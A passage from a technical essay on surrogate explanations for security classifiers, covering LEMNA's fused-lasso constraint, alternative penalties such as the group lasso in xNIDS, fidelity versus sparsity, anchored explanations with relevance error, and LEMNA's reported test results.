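Separating the two functions has the same effect on the error as halving S, and it also brings back the tie. In the fourth row, weights of 0.55 for the download function and 0.15 for each of the others produce the same two outputs with a single jump of 0.4. An analyst reading that list would think the launch function was as unimportant as the company name. In the last row, any split of 0.8 between the functions fits exactly and stays within the limit.

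Restoring the constraint that LEMNA left out would not solve this. With S at 0.4 and the company name in the middle, the name can have zero weight only if the functions' weights add up to at most 0.4, half of what the detector returns.

### When neighbours belong together

Machine code suits the fused lasso because an instruction occupies consecutive bytes. The bytes 83 ec 1c, for example, reserve 28 bytes on the stack, which functions often do when they start. In one example, Guo and colleagues report that LEMNA marked 83 and ec together as the main reason the classifier detected a function start. They make the same argument for text. In a product review, "not" is weak evidence of a complaint because it also occurs in "not bad", so they want the explanation to return the whole phrase "not worth the price".

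Listing features together is different from showing that they work together, though. Guo and colleagues expect the fused lasso to produce a surrogate of the form

f(x) = β1·x1 + β2·(x2 + x3) + β3·(x4 + x5) + …

and they present this as a way to capture decisions that depend on features occurring together. But x2 still contributes its full share when x3 is absent, just as the download function does in component B when the launch function is missing. The constraint changes how a weighted sum divides the credit among neighbours. It cannot make one feature's contribution depend on another.

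Even in code, the bytes that matter are not always next to each other. Another of their examples is a function that begins b8 e7 20 19 08 2d e4 20 19 08. The byte b8 loads a constant into a register, and 2d subtracts another constant from it. This pair of instructions is typical of two utility functions that the compiler adds. The first constant takes up the four bytes between b8 and 2d. Under a tight limit, if both instruction bytes get higher weights, the bytes between them must too, whether or not the network uses the constant.

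The order of features in a table usually comes from whoever wrote the program that extracts them. The published LEMNA explanations for PDF files list features 31, 33, 56, 112 and 114. No two of these are neighbours, even though 31 and 33 both concern JavaScript, and 112 and 114 both concern the field naming the software that produced the file. If the numbers give their positions in the list, a tight limit would also raise the weights of features 32 and 113. In a random ordering of 135 features, a given pair of related features would have a 2/135 chance, or about 1.5%, of being neighbours.

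Being neighbours can even be a sign that two features exclude each other. Wei and colleagues give the example of network packets, whose feature lists put TCP next to UDP. These are alternative ways of transmitting data, so a packet that uses one does not use the other. An explainer that pushes their weights closer together makes it harder to see which one affected the detector's output.

For tabular data, researchers who use LEMNA generally switch the constraint off. Guo and colleagues do this for the PDF classifier by setting S to 10,000. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, a 2019 comparison, uses the same value for two malware classifiers with unordered features. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning for computer security, sets S to 10, explaining that its features have no temporal structure. In these cases LEMNA fits a mixture of ordinary regressions,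 with no effective limit on the weights or the jumps between them.

### What S means at the scale of the inputs

For byte sequences, Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001. Whether this bound is tight depends on the input's units, because a weight is a change in output per unit of input. Their network for finding function starts takes each byte as a number from 0 to 255. In their introductory example for LEMNA, the bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c become 144, 144, 144, 144, 131, 236 and 76, and the network gives a probability of 0.99 that a function starts at 131 and 0.01 at every other position. They do not specify whether the surrogate uses these numbers or on/off masks.

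With on/off masks, the limit forces all the weights to be nearly equal. The jumps between two positions add up to at least the difference between their weights, so no two weights can differ by more than 0.0001. Removing any five bytes therefore has the same effect on a component's output as removing any other five, to within 0.0005. The output depends almost entirely on how many of the 200 bytes are still present, since the choice of which ones to keep can shift it by at most 0.01.

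With byte values, the same limit is 255 times looser. The effects of removing two different sets of five bytes, all of value 255, can then differ by up to 0.13. Over a full sequence, the differences between weights can change the output by more than its entire range of 0 to 1. The surrogate can distinguish bytes, but it treats their values as quantities. With equal weights, ec (236) contributes about three times as much as 4c (76), although the numbers are only codes.

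A very small S also restricts the shape of the explanation. When the weights are nearly equal, each small jump between adjacent weights improves the fit roughly in proportion to its size. Since S caps the total size of the jumps, the best fit generally has a single jump, at the position where it helps most. The weights then take only two values, one before that position and one after it. In the running example with the functions side by side, S = 0.0001 gives weights of 0.3077, 0.3077 and 0.3076. The ranking is correct, by a margin of 0.0001. But in a sequence of 200 bytes, a hundred could tie for first place, and a top-five list would be an arbitrary selection from them.

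Guo and colleagues mark individual bytes in four colours, from red for the most important to yellow, but two flat stretches of weights would have at most two distinct values, too few for four colours. Their surrogate may therefore have worked with byte values, or the program may have applied a looser limit or broken ties between equal weights. Their sensitivity test does not show which of these happened, because the only other value of S it reports is 0.001.

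The released code does not resolve the question either. The description of *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models* gives no value for S and refers users to the Python files for all such settings. The program loads the genlasso package, which adds λ times the sum of the jumps to the squared gaps, rather than setting a limit on the jumps, and computes the weights for a range of λ. The package has a separate function for the variant that also penalises the size of the weights.

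A limit S and a penalty λ give the same weights if they match, but the matching values differ for every explained input, so a program that used one λ throughout would apply a different S to each file. In the running example with neighbouring functions, adding 0.1 times the jumps to the average squared gap has the same effect as S = 0.075. If the detector returned 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same penalty would remove the jumps, as S = 0 does.

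The PDF classifier's features are either on or off, so the units of the weights are clear. Its 135 features form 134 neighbouring pairs. Neighbouring weights would have to differ by about 75 on average to reach the limit of 10,000, although a weight of 1 is enough to move the score across its whole range.

Units can distort the ranking even when the constraint is off. *SoK* reports SHAP, LIME and LEMNA explanations of a network flow. LEMNA gives a weight of 1.0 to dTos, the type of service at the destination, and weights below 10⁻⁹ to the other features in its list, but dTos is 0 in this flow. If the weights apply to the raw values, the top-ranked feature adds nothing to the weighted sum, while the start time, a ten-digit number with a weight of 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, adds about 0.06. According to *SoK*, LEMNA should do better on tables if the features are first divided into ranges.

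### More weights than copies

Besides making the explanation easier to read, the constraint limits overfitting. With Guo and colleagues' settings for the function finder, each component has 200 weights but only about 83 altered copies on average. Without a constraint, fitting a component means solving about 83 equations in 200 unknowns, which normally have infinitely many exact solutions. The error on those copies would be zero even if the outputs were random numbers, so a perfect fit would be no evidence about the classifier.

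The function finder has to rule out most of these solutions, and it uses the fused lasso to do so. At S = 0, each component has a single weight for all bytes, and the mixture has 18 parameters instead of 1,212. A small positive S allows a few jumps in the weights. Keeping S small makes the weights far easier to estimate, but it also biases them towards each other. In the running example, S = 0 raised the company name's weight from 0 to 0.31.

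Results on mixtures of regressions indicate how scarce the data is. One way to fit such a mixture is to treat it as subspace clustering, which sorts data points according to the flat surface on which they lie. *Sparse Mixed Linear Regression with Guarantees* notes that this approach typically needs on the order of d² measurements for a unique solution, where d is the number of features. That is 18,225 for 135 features and 40,000 for 200. The true requirement could be several times smaller or larger, and structure in the weights can reduce it, but 500 is far below these figures. EM's tendency to stop at poor solutions, which Yen, Lee and colleagues also note in *MixLasso*, adds to the instability.

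With S at 10,000, the constraint does not help the PDF surrogate, so the outcome depends on how many features are active in the file. With 40 active features, least squares can usually estimate the 40 weights from about 83 copies. With 100 it cannot, because many sets of weights fit the copies exactly, and the explanation depends on which set the program returns.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) reduces the problem by using three components instead of six while keeping 500 copies. This halves the number of parameters and doubles the copies available to each component. For its two classifiers of code sequences, the paper sets S to 0.001, ten times the value in the LEMNA paper.

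An explainer can also produce more data, which statisticians can rarely do. Each new copy requires one query to the classifier. Computing time is the obstacle, since an explanation already takes about ten seconds with 500 copies. To give each of six equal components twice as many copies as weights, LEMNA would need 2,400 copies for the function finder and 1,620 for the PDF classifier. Least squares could then estimate the weights without a penalty, provided that the copies vary enough within each component. The analyst would have 200 separate weights, so a penalty or a shorter list would still be needed for readability.

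### Penalties that do not depend on order

Other penalties make different assumptions about which features are related. The lasso makes none, so when two features are interchangeable in the data, the explanation may include either or both.

The elastic net relies on correlation between features. This suited the 2017 preprint by Guo and colleagues, because the pixels in real images of handwritten digits are highly correlated. But if the explainer uses random masks that switch each feature on or off independently, the features are uncorrelated in the sample, however closely related they are in real files. Sorting the copies into components can create correlation. In component B, both functions are on in every copy, which is why the ridge part of the penalty produces the even split.

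The group lasso requires the user to divide the features into groups beforehand. It then charges for each group as a whole:

Σq √pq·‖βq‖

Here βq is the list of weights in group q, pq is the number of features in the group, and ‖βq‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This square root has a sharp corner only where all the weights in the group are zero, so the penalty removes whole groups but not normally single members. The factor √pq adjusts for the size of the group. A group's penalty is the same as under the lasso if all its weights are equal, and larger otherwise.

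The sparse group lasso adds an ordinary lasso penalty, so that it can also drop individual features from a group it keeps. Wei and colleagues use it in xNIDS:

(1 − α)·λ·Σq √pq·‖βq‖ + α·λ·Σj |βj|

The setting α divides the penalty between groups and individual features. The penalty is the group lasso when α = 0 and the lasso when α = 1. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so 95% of the penalty falls on groups.

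The table gives the value of each penalty for three lists of weights from the running example, with λ = 1. The two functions form one group and the company name forms another. The lower the value, the more the penalty favours the list.

| Penalty | What it assumes about related features | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.31, 0.31, 0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
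| Ridge part of the elastic net | they are correlated in the sample | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Jumps, functions side by side | they are neighbours | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jumps, company name between them | they are neighbours | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Group lasso | the user knows the groups | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Sparse group lasso, α = 0.05 | the user knows the groups, but some members may be irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

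Only the two group penalties are lowest for the list that names both functions and leaves out the company name, whatever the order of the columns. The penalty on jumps is always lowest for the flat list, and it differs between the other two lists only when the functions are in neighbouring columns. The ridge part is also slightly lower for the flat list, though in an elastic net the lasso part works against this.

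A group penalty also doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. If TCP and UDP are in the same group, the weights (0.4, −0.4) have the same penalty as (0.4, 0.4), so the surrogate can show that one makes an alarm more likely and the other makes it less likely. Under the fused lasso, (0.4, −0.4) uses 0.8 of S and (0.4, 0.4) uses none.

Finding the right groups is difficult. Wei and colleagues use the target detector's own grouping if it is available. Otherwise they cluster the features by their correlations in a relevant data set. If they have no such data, they put each feature in its own group, so ‖βq‖ is the absolute value of one weight and the sparse group lasso becomes the ordinary lasso. Each feature can belong to only one group, so the user has to decide whether a TCP port number belongs with the other TCP fields or with the other port numbers.

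Intrusion detectors often use earlier packets to classify the current one, so xNIDS repeats the groups for each earlier packet it identifies as relevant. With ten groups per packet, the current packet and four earlier ones give 50 groups. The fitting program first checks whether each whole group can be dropped, then adjusts individual weights only in the groups that remain. It repeats these steps until the weights converge.

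The strength of this penalty depends on the units as much as S does. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.2 after searching over possible values for their detectors. In the running example, with all eight masks and their version of the squared error, every weight would be zero for any λ of 0.1 or more, so the explanation would be blank.

xNIDS also gives up LEMNA's mixture and returns to a single weighted sum, over the features of the current packet and the earlier ones. That avoids the problem of dividing a few hundred copies among several components. But a header field then makes the same contribution whatever the other fields contain, so grouping TCP with its port number cannot show that the port matters only in TCP packets.

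## How much fidelity does a short explanation give up?

The penalties in LEMNA and xNIDS influence which features appear in a short explanation, but they do not measure how much fidelity is lost by keeping it short. An analyst can measure this loss by finding, for each limit k, the lowest fidelity error that any weighted sum of at most k features can reach. These errors, listed from k = 0 upwards, form the frontier between fidelity and sparsity. For the small detector, they are 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

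The frontier never rises as the feature budget grows, because a surrogate with two features also satisfies a budget of three. An explainer can do worse than the frontier if it selects the wrong features or gives them the wrong weights, but it can't do better. A poor explanation may therefore come from a poor explainer or from a classifier that no short weighted sum can match.

### Smaller neighbourhoods

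The frontier depends on both the classifier and the neighbourhood. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe in *Understanding surrogate explanations* how it shifts when the neighbourhood shrinks. A curved decision boundary is closer to straight within a smaller region, so a surrogate of the same length can be more accurate there, or a shorter one equally accurate.

Experiments on small data sets fitted surrogates to 2,000 points drawn from a ball around the explained input, and repeated the fit for balls of different radii. On diabetes data, the surrogates were logistic regressions with a lasso penalty. As the radius shrank, these surrogates agreed with the classifier's labels more often and, under strong penalties, used fewer features.

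The small detector shows the same effect, with a complication. Suppose each feature stays on with probability p, independently of the others, instead of the even chance assumed so far. The best surrogates then have fidelity errors of 0.64·p²(1 − p²) with no features, 0.64·p²(1 − p) with one and 0.64·p²(1 − p)² with two or more. R-squared is in brackets.

| Budget k | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
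|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 (0) | 0.160 (0) | 0.098 (0) |
| 1 | 0.080 (0.33) | 0.094 (0.41) | 0.052 (0.47) |
| 2 or 3 | 0.040 (0.67) | 0.028 (0.82) | 0.005 (0.95) |

With two features, the error drops to an eighth of its original value. With one feature, the error first rises, because at p = 0.7 nearly half the copies contain both functions and the detector's output varies more. R-squared accounts for this variation and improves at every step, so it is the better measure for comparing neighbourhoods of different sizes.

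A surrogate fitted to a smaller region can be more accurate there, but it has less of what Poyiadzi and colleagues call coverage, because it applies to fewer inputs. Changing the size of the region can even reverse the explanation. On an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, the weight of one feature changed from positive to negative as the radius shrank. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii and showing the user how the accuracy and the weights change.

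### A budget or a penalty

A sparsity budget limits the number of features in an explanation but doesn't constrain their weights, whereas the lasso's L1 penalty shrinks the weights. The penalty controls the number of features only indirectly, through λ, so the same λ may give three features for one file and thirty for another.

The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, because the penalty still applies after a feature has entered. The program stops increasing a weight when a little more would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the error, even though the fit could still improve. Suppose the small detector adds 0.1 to its score for a company name. Its least-squares weights over the eight masks are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. To remove the company name, the lasso needs λ = 0.05, which also lowers the functions' weights to 0.3 each. The fidelity error is then 0.0475, whereas a limit of two features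 with unpenalized weights gives 0.0425. Leaving out the company name adds 0.0025 to the error, and the shrinkage adds another 0.005. LIME's refit avoids the error from shrinkage.

Some shrinkage can be useful when data is scarce, because weights fitted to a small sample tend to reflect its noise and shrinking them reduces that effect. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) compares methods for general regression problems and reports that shrinkage improved the results of exact feature selection. Shrinkage is less necessary for an explainer that can query the classifier without limit.

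A budget is harder to work with than a penalty, because finding the best k features is NP-hard. A method that always found them quickly would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For example, suppose there are 30 altered copies and a long list of features, each of which is on in exactly three copies. The classifier returns 1 for every copy, and the surrogate has no intercept. Any ten features are on in 30 places altogether, so they can reproduce the outputs exactly only if each copy has exactly one of them on. An exact method for selecting features would therefore solve a standard NP-complete problem, which is to choose sets of three that cover everything once without overlapping.

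This describes the worst case. When the features in the sample are independent and equally variable, as they are in the eight masks, the error splits into one term per feature, so the best k features are the ones with the largest weights. A large sample of random masks nearly meets these conditions, but real files do not because many of their features occur together.

Exact selection is more practical than the theory suggests. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, treated it as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They mention an older program, leaps, that handles up to about 30 features. According to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), modern solvers can handle problems with hundreds and even thousands of features.

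### Relevance, fidelity and anchoring

An analyst who reads a list of five features usually wants to know whether files that share those features would get the same verdict. Relevance error, unlike average error, measures this. *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025) applied the idea to models that predict numbers, and Koriche and colleagues extended it to classifiers in 2026.

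In their setting every feature is either −1 or +1, and the classifier's output lies between −1 and +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, one of which belongs to a constant, so that the intercept counts towards the budget. It has to meet two conditions. At most k weights may differ from zero, and the weighted sum at the explained input x must equal the classifier's output:

w·x = f(x)

The anchoring condition requires the contributions in an explanation to add up to the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, a customer is offered a loan at an interest rate of 8%. An explanation with a budget of two features might attribute −3 percentage points to her low debt and +11 to her short credit history, which add up to the 8% she was offered.

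Koriche and colleagues pose three problems under these conditions. In each, the task is to find the weights that minimize the quantity on the right.

| Problem | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Relevance | average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over inputs z with w·z = w·x |
| Fidelity | average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over the whole neighbourhood |
| Sampled fidelity | average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over m random copies |

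The relevance error covers only inputs that are equivalent to x under the explanation because they have the same weighted sum. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the share of these inputs that get the other label. If a bank's model approves a loan and the explanation uses income and debt, a relevance error of 0.02 means that the model would refuse 2% of applicants with the same income and debt.

Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks. A program would have to search through the possible sets of features and, for each one, count how the network labels an exponential number of inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines this kind of search and counting. Fidelity error can be estimated well from a random sample, without such a count. Selecting the features is still NP-hard, but manageable at moderate size.

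The change of problem is only worthwhile if low fidelity error implies low relevance error. Koriche and colleagues prove that it does for a neighbourhood in which the probability of an input falls by a factor of e^−σ with each changed feature. Each feature then keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). A larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood, the opposite of the kernel width in LIME. At σ = 0 half the features change on average, at σ = 1 about 27% and at σ = 1.75 about 15%. For any anchored explanation with at most k weights,

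relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

On every input equivalent to x, the surrogate gives w·x, which equals f(x) because of anchoring. So the classifier's departure from the explained decision on these inputs equals the surrogate's error on them. That error is part of the total fidelity error, so the relevance error multiplied by the share of equivalent inputs cannot exceed the fidelity error. An input is equivalent to x whenever all the features in the explanation keep their values, which happens with probability at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k.

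For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1 and about 2.2 at σ = 1.75. Smaller neighbourhoods and shorter explanations make the guarantee tighter.

### Anchoring the small detector

The running example shows the effect of anchoring and its drawback. The errors below are again for the original detector and eight equally weighted masks, without the division by four and without counting the intercept.

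| Budget k | Lowest fidelity error | Lowest fidelity error with anchoring | Relevance error with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0 |

With a budget of one feature, the anchored surrogate is 0.8·z1. Half the masks keep the download function, and on half of those the detector returns 0 instead of 0.8, which gives a relevance error of 0.32. This is twice the fidelity error, the most the theorem allows for one feature at σ = 0.

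With two features, the anchored surrogate is −0.27 + 0.53·z1 + 0.53·z2. Its relevance error is zero because every file with both functions gets 0.8. Its fidelity error is still 0.053 because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the scores of files that lack one or both functions. The theorem holds in one direction only, because a list of features can fully determine the decision even if the surrogate built on it fits badly elsewhere.

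The last row shows a drawback of anchoring that the theorem does not cover. With a budget of three, the best anchored surrogate is −0.3 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.1·z3, which gives weight to the company name even though the detector does not use it. Anchoring has to raise the surrogate's output at the flagged file from 0.6 to 0.8, and spreading this correction over more features adds less error on the other masks. An anchored explanation with a larger budget than it needs can therefore include an irrelevant feature that the unanchored fit to the same eight masks would leave out.

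### Two ways to find an anchored explanation

Koriche and colleagues solve the sampled problem exactly with a mixed integer program. Each feature gets a switch uj that is 0 or 1, and its weight must lie between −uj and uj, so a switch at 0 forces the weight to zero. At most k switches can be 1. Solvers for such programs typically split the problem into cases, with a given feature in or out, and calculate the lowest error each case could achieve. If that error is higher than the error of the best explanation found so far, the solver discards the case. In the worst case, it must still examine exponentially many cases.

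Their faster method, iterative hard thresholding, starts from an explanation containing only the constant, so the surrogate gives f(x) everywhere. In each round, it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the sampled error most steeply. It then replaces the result with the nearest list of weights that satisfies both the budget and the anchoring condition.

Keeping the k largest weights does not always give the nearest list. Suppose two weights are −0.5 and 0.4, only one may stay, and the explained input has both features at +1 and an output of 1. The weight −0.5 has the larger absolute value, but moving it to 1 is a change of 1.5, while moving 0.4 to 1 is a change of only 0.6. The algorithm's selection rule accounts for this and finds the exact answer quickly.

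The guarantees for both methods are very loose. For k = 5 and σ = 1, the theoretical bound on the error of iterative hard thresholding is about 516 times the optimum, plus a small tolerance. In the experiments, its average error on each data set was at most 6% above the exact solver's. The random neighbourhood probably helps, because it changes features independently, which keeps the problem close to the easy case where the largest weights are the right ones. For the sampling step with 100 features, the theory requires about 2.9 million copies to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1, but in practice 5,000 were enough to estimate it to within 0.005.

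### Results on sixteen data sets

Koriche and colleagues tested their methods on 16 public data sets, half for classification and half for regression (predicting numbers). The data sets cover topics such as credit applications, heart disease, house prices and bicycle hire. After conversion, each had between 12 and 1,652 on/off features. The target models were small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 100 units for classification and three layers for regression. For each data set, the researchers explained ten randomly chosen inputs (160 in total), with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 altered copies. All the explainers received the same copies.

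They compared LIME with their exact solver and with a dense relaxation, which keeps the anchoring condition and allows any number of features but limits the sum of the absolute weights to 5. The relaxation's error is a lower limit on the error of any anchored explanation with five weights. The table gives averages over ten inputs for six of the data sets.

| Data set | Features | Fidelity error: LIME | Fidelity error: exact solver | Fidelity error: dense relaxation | Relevance error: LIME | Relevance error: exact solver |
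|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.094 | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.114 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.190 | 0.224 | 0.124 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.077 | 0.133 | 0.102 |
| Cancer Drug Response (regression) | 1,652 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.038 |

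The difference in error between the exact solver and the dense relaxation measures the fidelity lost by using only five weights. On the eight classification data sets, the five-weight error was 19% to 81% higher, with larger increases on the data sets with the most features. On the cancer data it was about six times as high, but the dense explanation used more than 1,400 weights on average, too many to read. For Credit Approval, most of the error remained even when the surrogate could use every feature, so allowing more features would have helped little, as in the small detector.

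On Nomao, the solver proved its explanation was optimal for only two of the ten inputs within its 120-second limit. The average of 0.224 is therefore the best it found, and the true optimum lies between 0.124 and 0.224. On data sets with up to 69 features, the solver proved optimality every time. Iterative hard thresholding took less than 0.15 seconds on every data set.

An error of 0.224 is large here, because the networks return only −1 or +1 and a surrogate that always gives their average output has an error of at most 0.25. The average R-squared on Nomao can therefore be no higher than 0.10 for the exact solver's explanations, 0.24 for LIME's, and about 0.50 for the dense relaxation's. By this measure, no explanation of five weights came close to describing how the network behaves around these inputs.

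The relevance error is easier to interpret. Among altered copies that matched the explained input on the features LIME listed, the Nomao network gave the opposite label about 40% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the anchored explanations. Results varied widely between inputs, with standard deviations of 0.244 for LIME and 0.125 for the exact solver. However, LIME's average relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other, and in the median case it was 1.3 times as high.

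The theorem guarantees little at these error levels. Multiplying 0.224 by 4.8 gives more than 1, the highest value that relevance error can take. For all eight classification data sets, the guaranteed limit is about 0.5 or higher, no better than chance. The measured relevance errors were far lower, never more than 1.95 times the fidelity error for either anchored method. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 16 data sets and does not follow from the proof.

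### How much of the difference comes from anchoring?

LIME did not meet the anchoring condition in any of the 160 tasks. The average gap between its surrogate and the network at the explained input ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 and was largest on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was more than 1, which is enough to put the surrogate closer to the wrong label than to the right one.

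Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's lower fidelity errors to its freedom to violate anchoring, and their evidence is good. When the exact solver has proved its result optimal, any five-weight surrogate with a lower error on the same copies must violate anchoring. LIME's advantage also had a correlation of 0.92 with the size of its anchoring gap. LIME had no advantage in 56 of the 160 tasks.

They also attribute LIME's higher relevance errors to the missing anchor, but the missing anchor alone does not explain them. Relevance error depends only on which inputs the explanation treats as equivalent, not on the surrogate's output. Adding a constant to LIME's surrogate would anchor it perfectly but leave its relevance error on Nomao at 0.405. LIME must therefore have chosen less informative features.

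Anchoring can influence that choice. In the running example, a free surrogate with only the download function gives 0.4 whenever that function is present, halfway between the detector's two possible scores. An anchored surrogate has to give 0.8, so it is off by 0.8 whenever the detector scores such a file 0. This increases the error from choosing features that leave the decision open. But LIME also selected its features by lasso and weighted the copies by distance, and the experiments include no exact solver without the anchoring condition, so they don't show how much anchoring contributed by itself.

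LIME was also at a disadvantage in the classification tasks because it received only the networks' final labels, although it normally works with probabilities. Its results might have been better with probabilities.

LIME did not improve with more data when Koriche and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 100,000 on four data sets. The relevance error of the anchored methods stopped falling at 1,000 copies on two of the data sets and at 5,000 on the other two. With 100 copies, the anchored methods already had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

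### What a larger budget buys

On the same four data sets, Koriche and colleagues raised the budget from one weight to eight, and the relevance error of both anchored methods fell with every additional weight. This drop was not guaranteed, because an additional weight can raise relevance error, though it can never raise the fidelity frontier. For instance, if the new feature counts against the explained decision, the inputs that share this feature may get the opposite label more often than before.

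LIME's relevance error was higher than that of the anchored methods at every budget. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, LIME's error did not fall steadily as the budget grew, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more reliable. At k = 8, it was about four times as high as the exact solver's. Koriche and colleagues did not publish the corresponding fidelity errors, so the experiment shows how relevance changes with the budget but not how fidelity does.

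Koriche and colleagues also varied σ from 0 to 1.75 with a fixed budget of five. The relevance error fell by a factor of about three on Adult and about 1.7 on the two regression tasks, consistent with Poyiadzi and colleagues' account of smaller neighbourhoods. COMPAS was again the exception. Its network was wrong about 40% of the time on new data, and Koriche and colleagues suspect that it had little local structure for an explanation to capture.

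None of these models is a security classifier. Nomao has 149 features, about as many as the PDF classifier in the LEMNA paper, but its features describe business listings and its network is much simpler than one that reads byte sequences. The results are a reason to check relevance as well as fidelity on malware detectors, but they do not show how large either error would be.

### How many features can people use?

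The psychological limits behind k = 5 come from George Miller's 1956 work on short-term memory and later research by Halford, Wilson and Phillips on interacting variables. Koriche and colleagues also support short explanations by citing work by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage and colleagues (2019) on how people use explanations of machine learning.

The older limits apply only loosely to an analyst at a screen, who can reread the list instead of remembering it. The limit of four or five concerns variables that interact, whereas the contributions in a weighted sum can be read one at a time. That limit would apply more directly to a surrogate with product terms such as 0.8·z1·z2. The evidence favours short explanations but does not show that five features are better than ten, the number MalGuard displays for Python packages.

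A budget can also count on/off features rather than the attributes a reader would count. Koriche and colleagues divide most numerical attributes into four ranges, each with its own on/off feature, so two of the five weights may concern different ranges of the same attribute, such as income. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest counting whole attributes instead, which would require a group version of their method. Group penalties like the one in xNIDS address a similar problem.

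A user who can see several options doesn't need to fix the budget in advance. *Pareto-Optimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes an algorithm that lists the explanations for which no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. It considers length, accuracy and the user's preferences among features. An analyst could then see whether a sixth feature brings a real improvement. Finding the best such explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, so the algorithms are approximate.

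### Changing the classifier instead

Research on image networks suggests another way to reduce the loss of fidelity in simple explanations. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations based on gradients, which show how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. Raw gradients look grainy, so methods such as SmoothGrad average them over noisy copies of the image. This amounts to explaining a smoother surrogate of the network.

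Mehrpanah and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by its expected frequency, not its number of features. This frequency is high when the explanation changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. They estimate the loss of faithfulness by how far a method shifts the frequency from that of the raw gradient. For an ordinary network trained on photographs, the raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 × 10⁻⁴. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimated loss was 0.104 × 10⁻⁴.

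Those two numbers add up to 0.390 for any method that lowers the frequency, because the gap is defined as the difference. The measurements therefore cannot test whether smoothing makes an explanation less faithful. That claim is based on the mathematical argument that smoothing removes sharp transitions the network relies on.

Their other experiment is more informative. They trained the same network with a smoother activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output. This smoother network produced a simpler explanation without a surrogate. Its raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad had achieved on the ordinary network.

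The small detector could also be changed to make it easier to explain. If its score were 0.4·z1 + 0.4·z2 instead of 0.8·z1·z2, a surrogate with two features would match it perfectly. But a program that can only download files would then score 0.4 instead of 0, so the change would also alter the detector's verdicts. An analyst who can only query a finished detector cannot make this change.

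## How did LEMNA perform in its own tests?

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two security classifiers, the function finder and the PDF malware classifier, and reported much lower errors than LIME's on both. They also tested whether a few features are enough to change or reproduce a classifier's decision.

### The classifiers and the baselines

Guo and colleagues compiled a standard collection of 2,200 programs at four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and trained a separate function-finding network for each level. At higher levels the compiler rearranges the code more freely to make it faster, so functions begin in more varied ways. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the same three bytes, 55 89 e5, but at O2 and O3 only 30% match any pattern analysts already know.

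Each network has eight recurrent units and reads the bytes in both directions. On the 30% of the data kept for testing, at least 98.57% of the function starts each network identified were real, and each network found at least 98.81% of the real ones. The O0 network misclassified four of almost 4.9 million bytes.

The PDF classifier is a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier inputs, with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The data are 4,999 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, described by 135 hand-designed features of their metadata and structure. Many of these features are counts, such as the number of JavaScript markers, and Guo and colleagues turned every non-zero value into 1. In the test set, 99.12% of the files the classifier flagged were malicious, and it caught 98.13% of the malware.

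Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME, which also used 500 altered copies per explanation, and with a method that picks features at random. They also tried SHAP and found it very slow and less accurate than LIME, but they give no figures for it.

### Approximation errors

The first test measures the root mean square error between the surrogate's output and the classifier's probability over the test inputs. The last column of the table shows LIME's error divided by LEMNA's.

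| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

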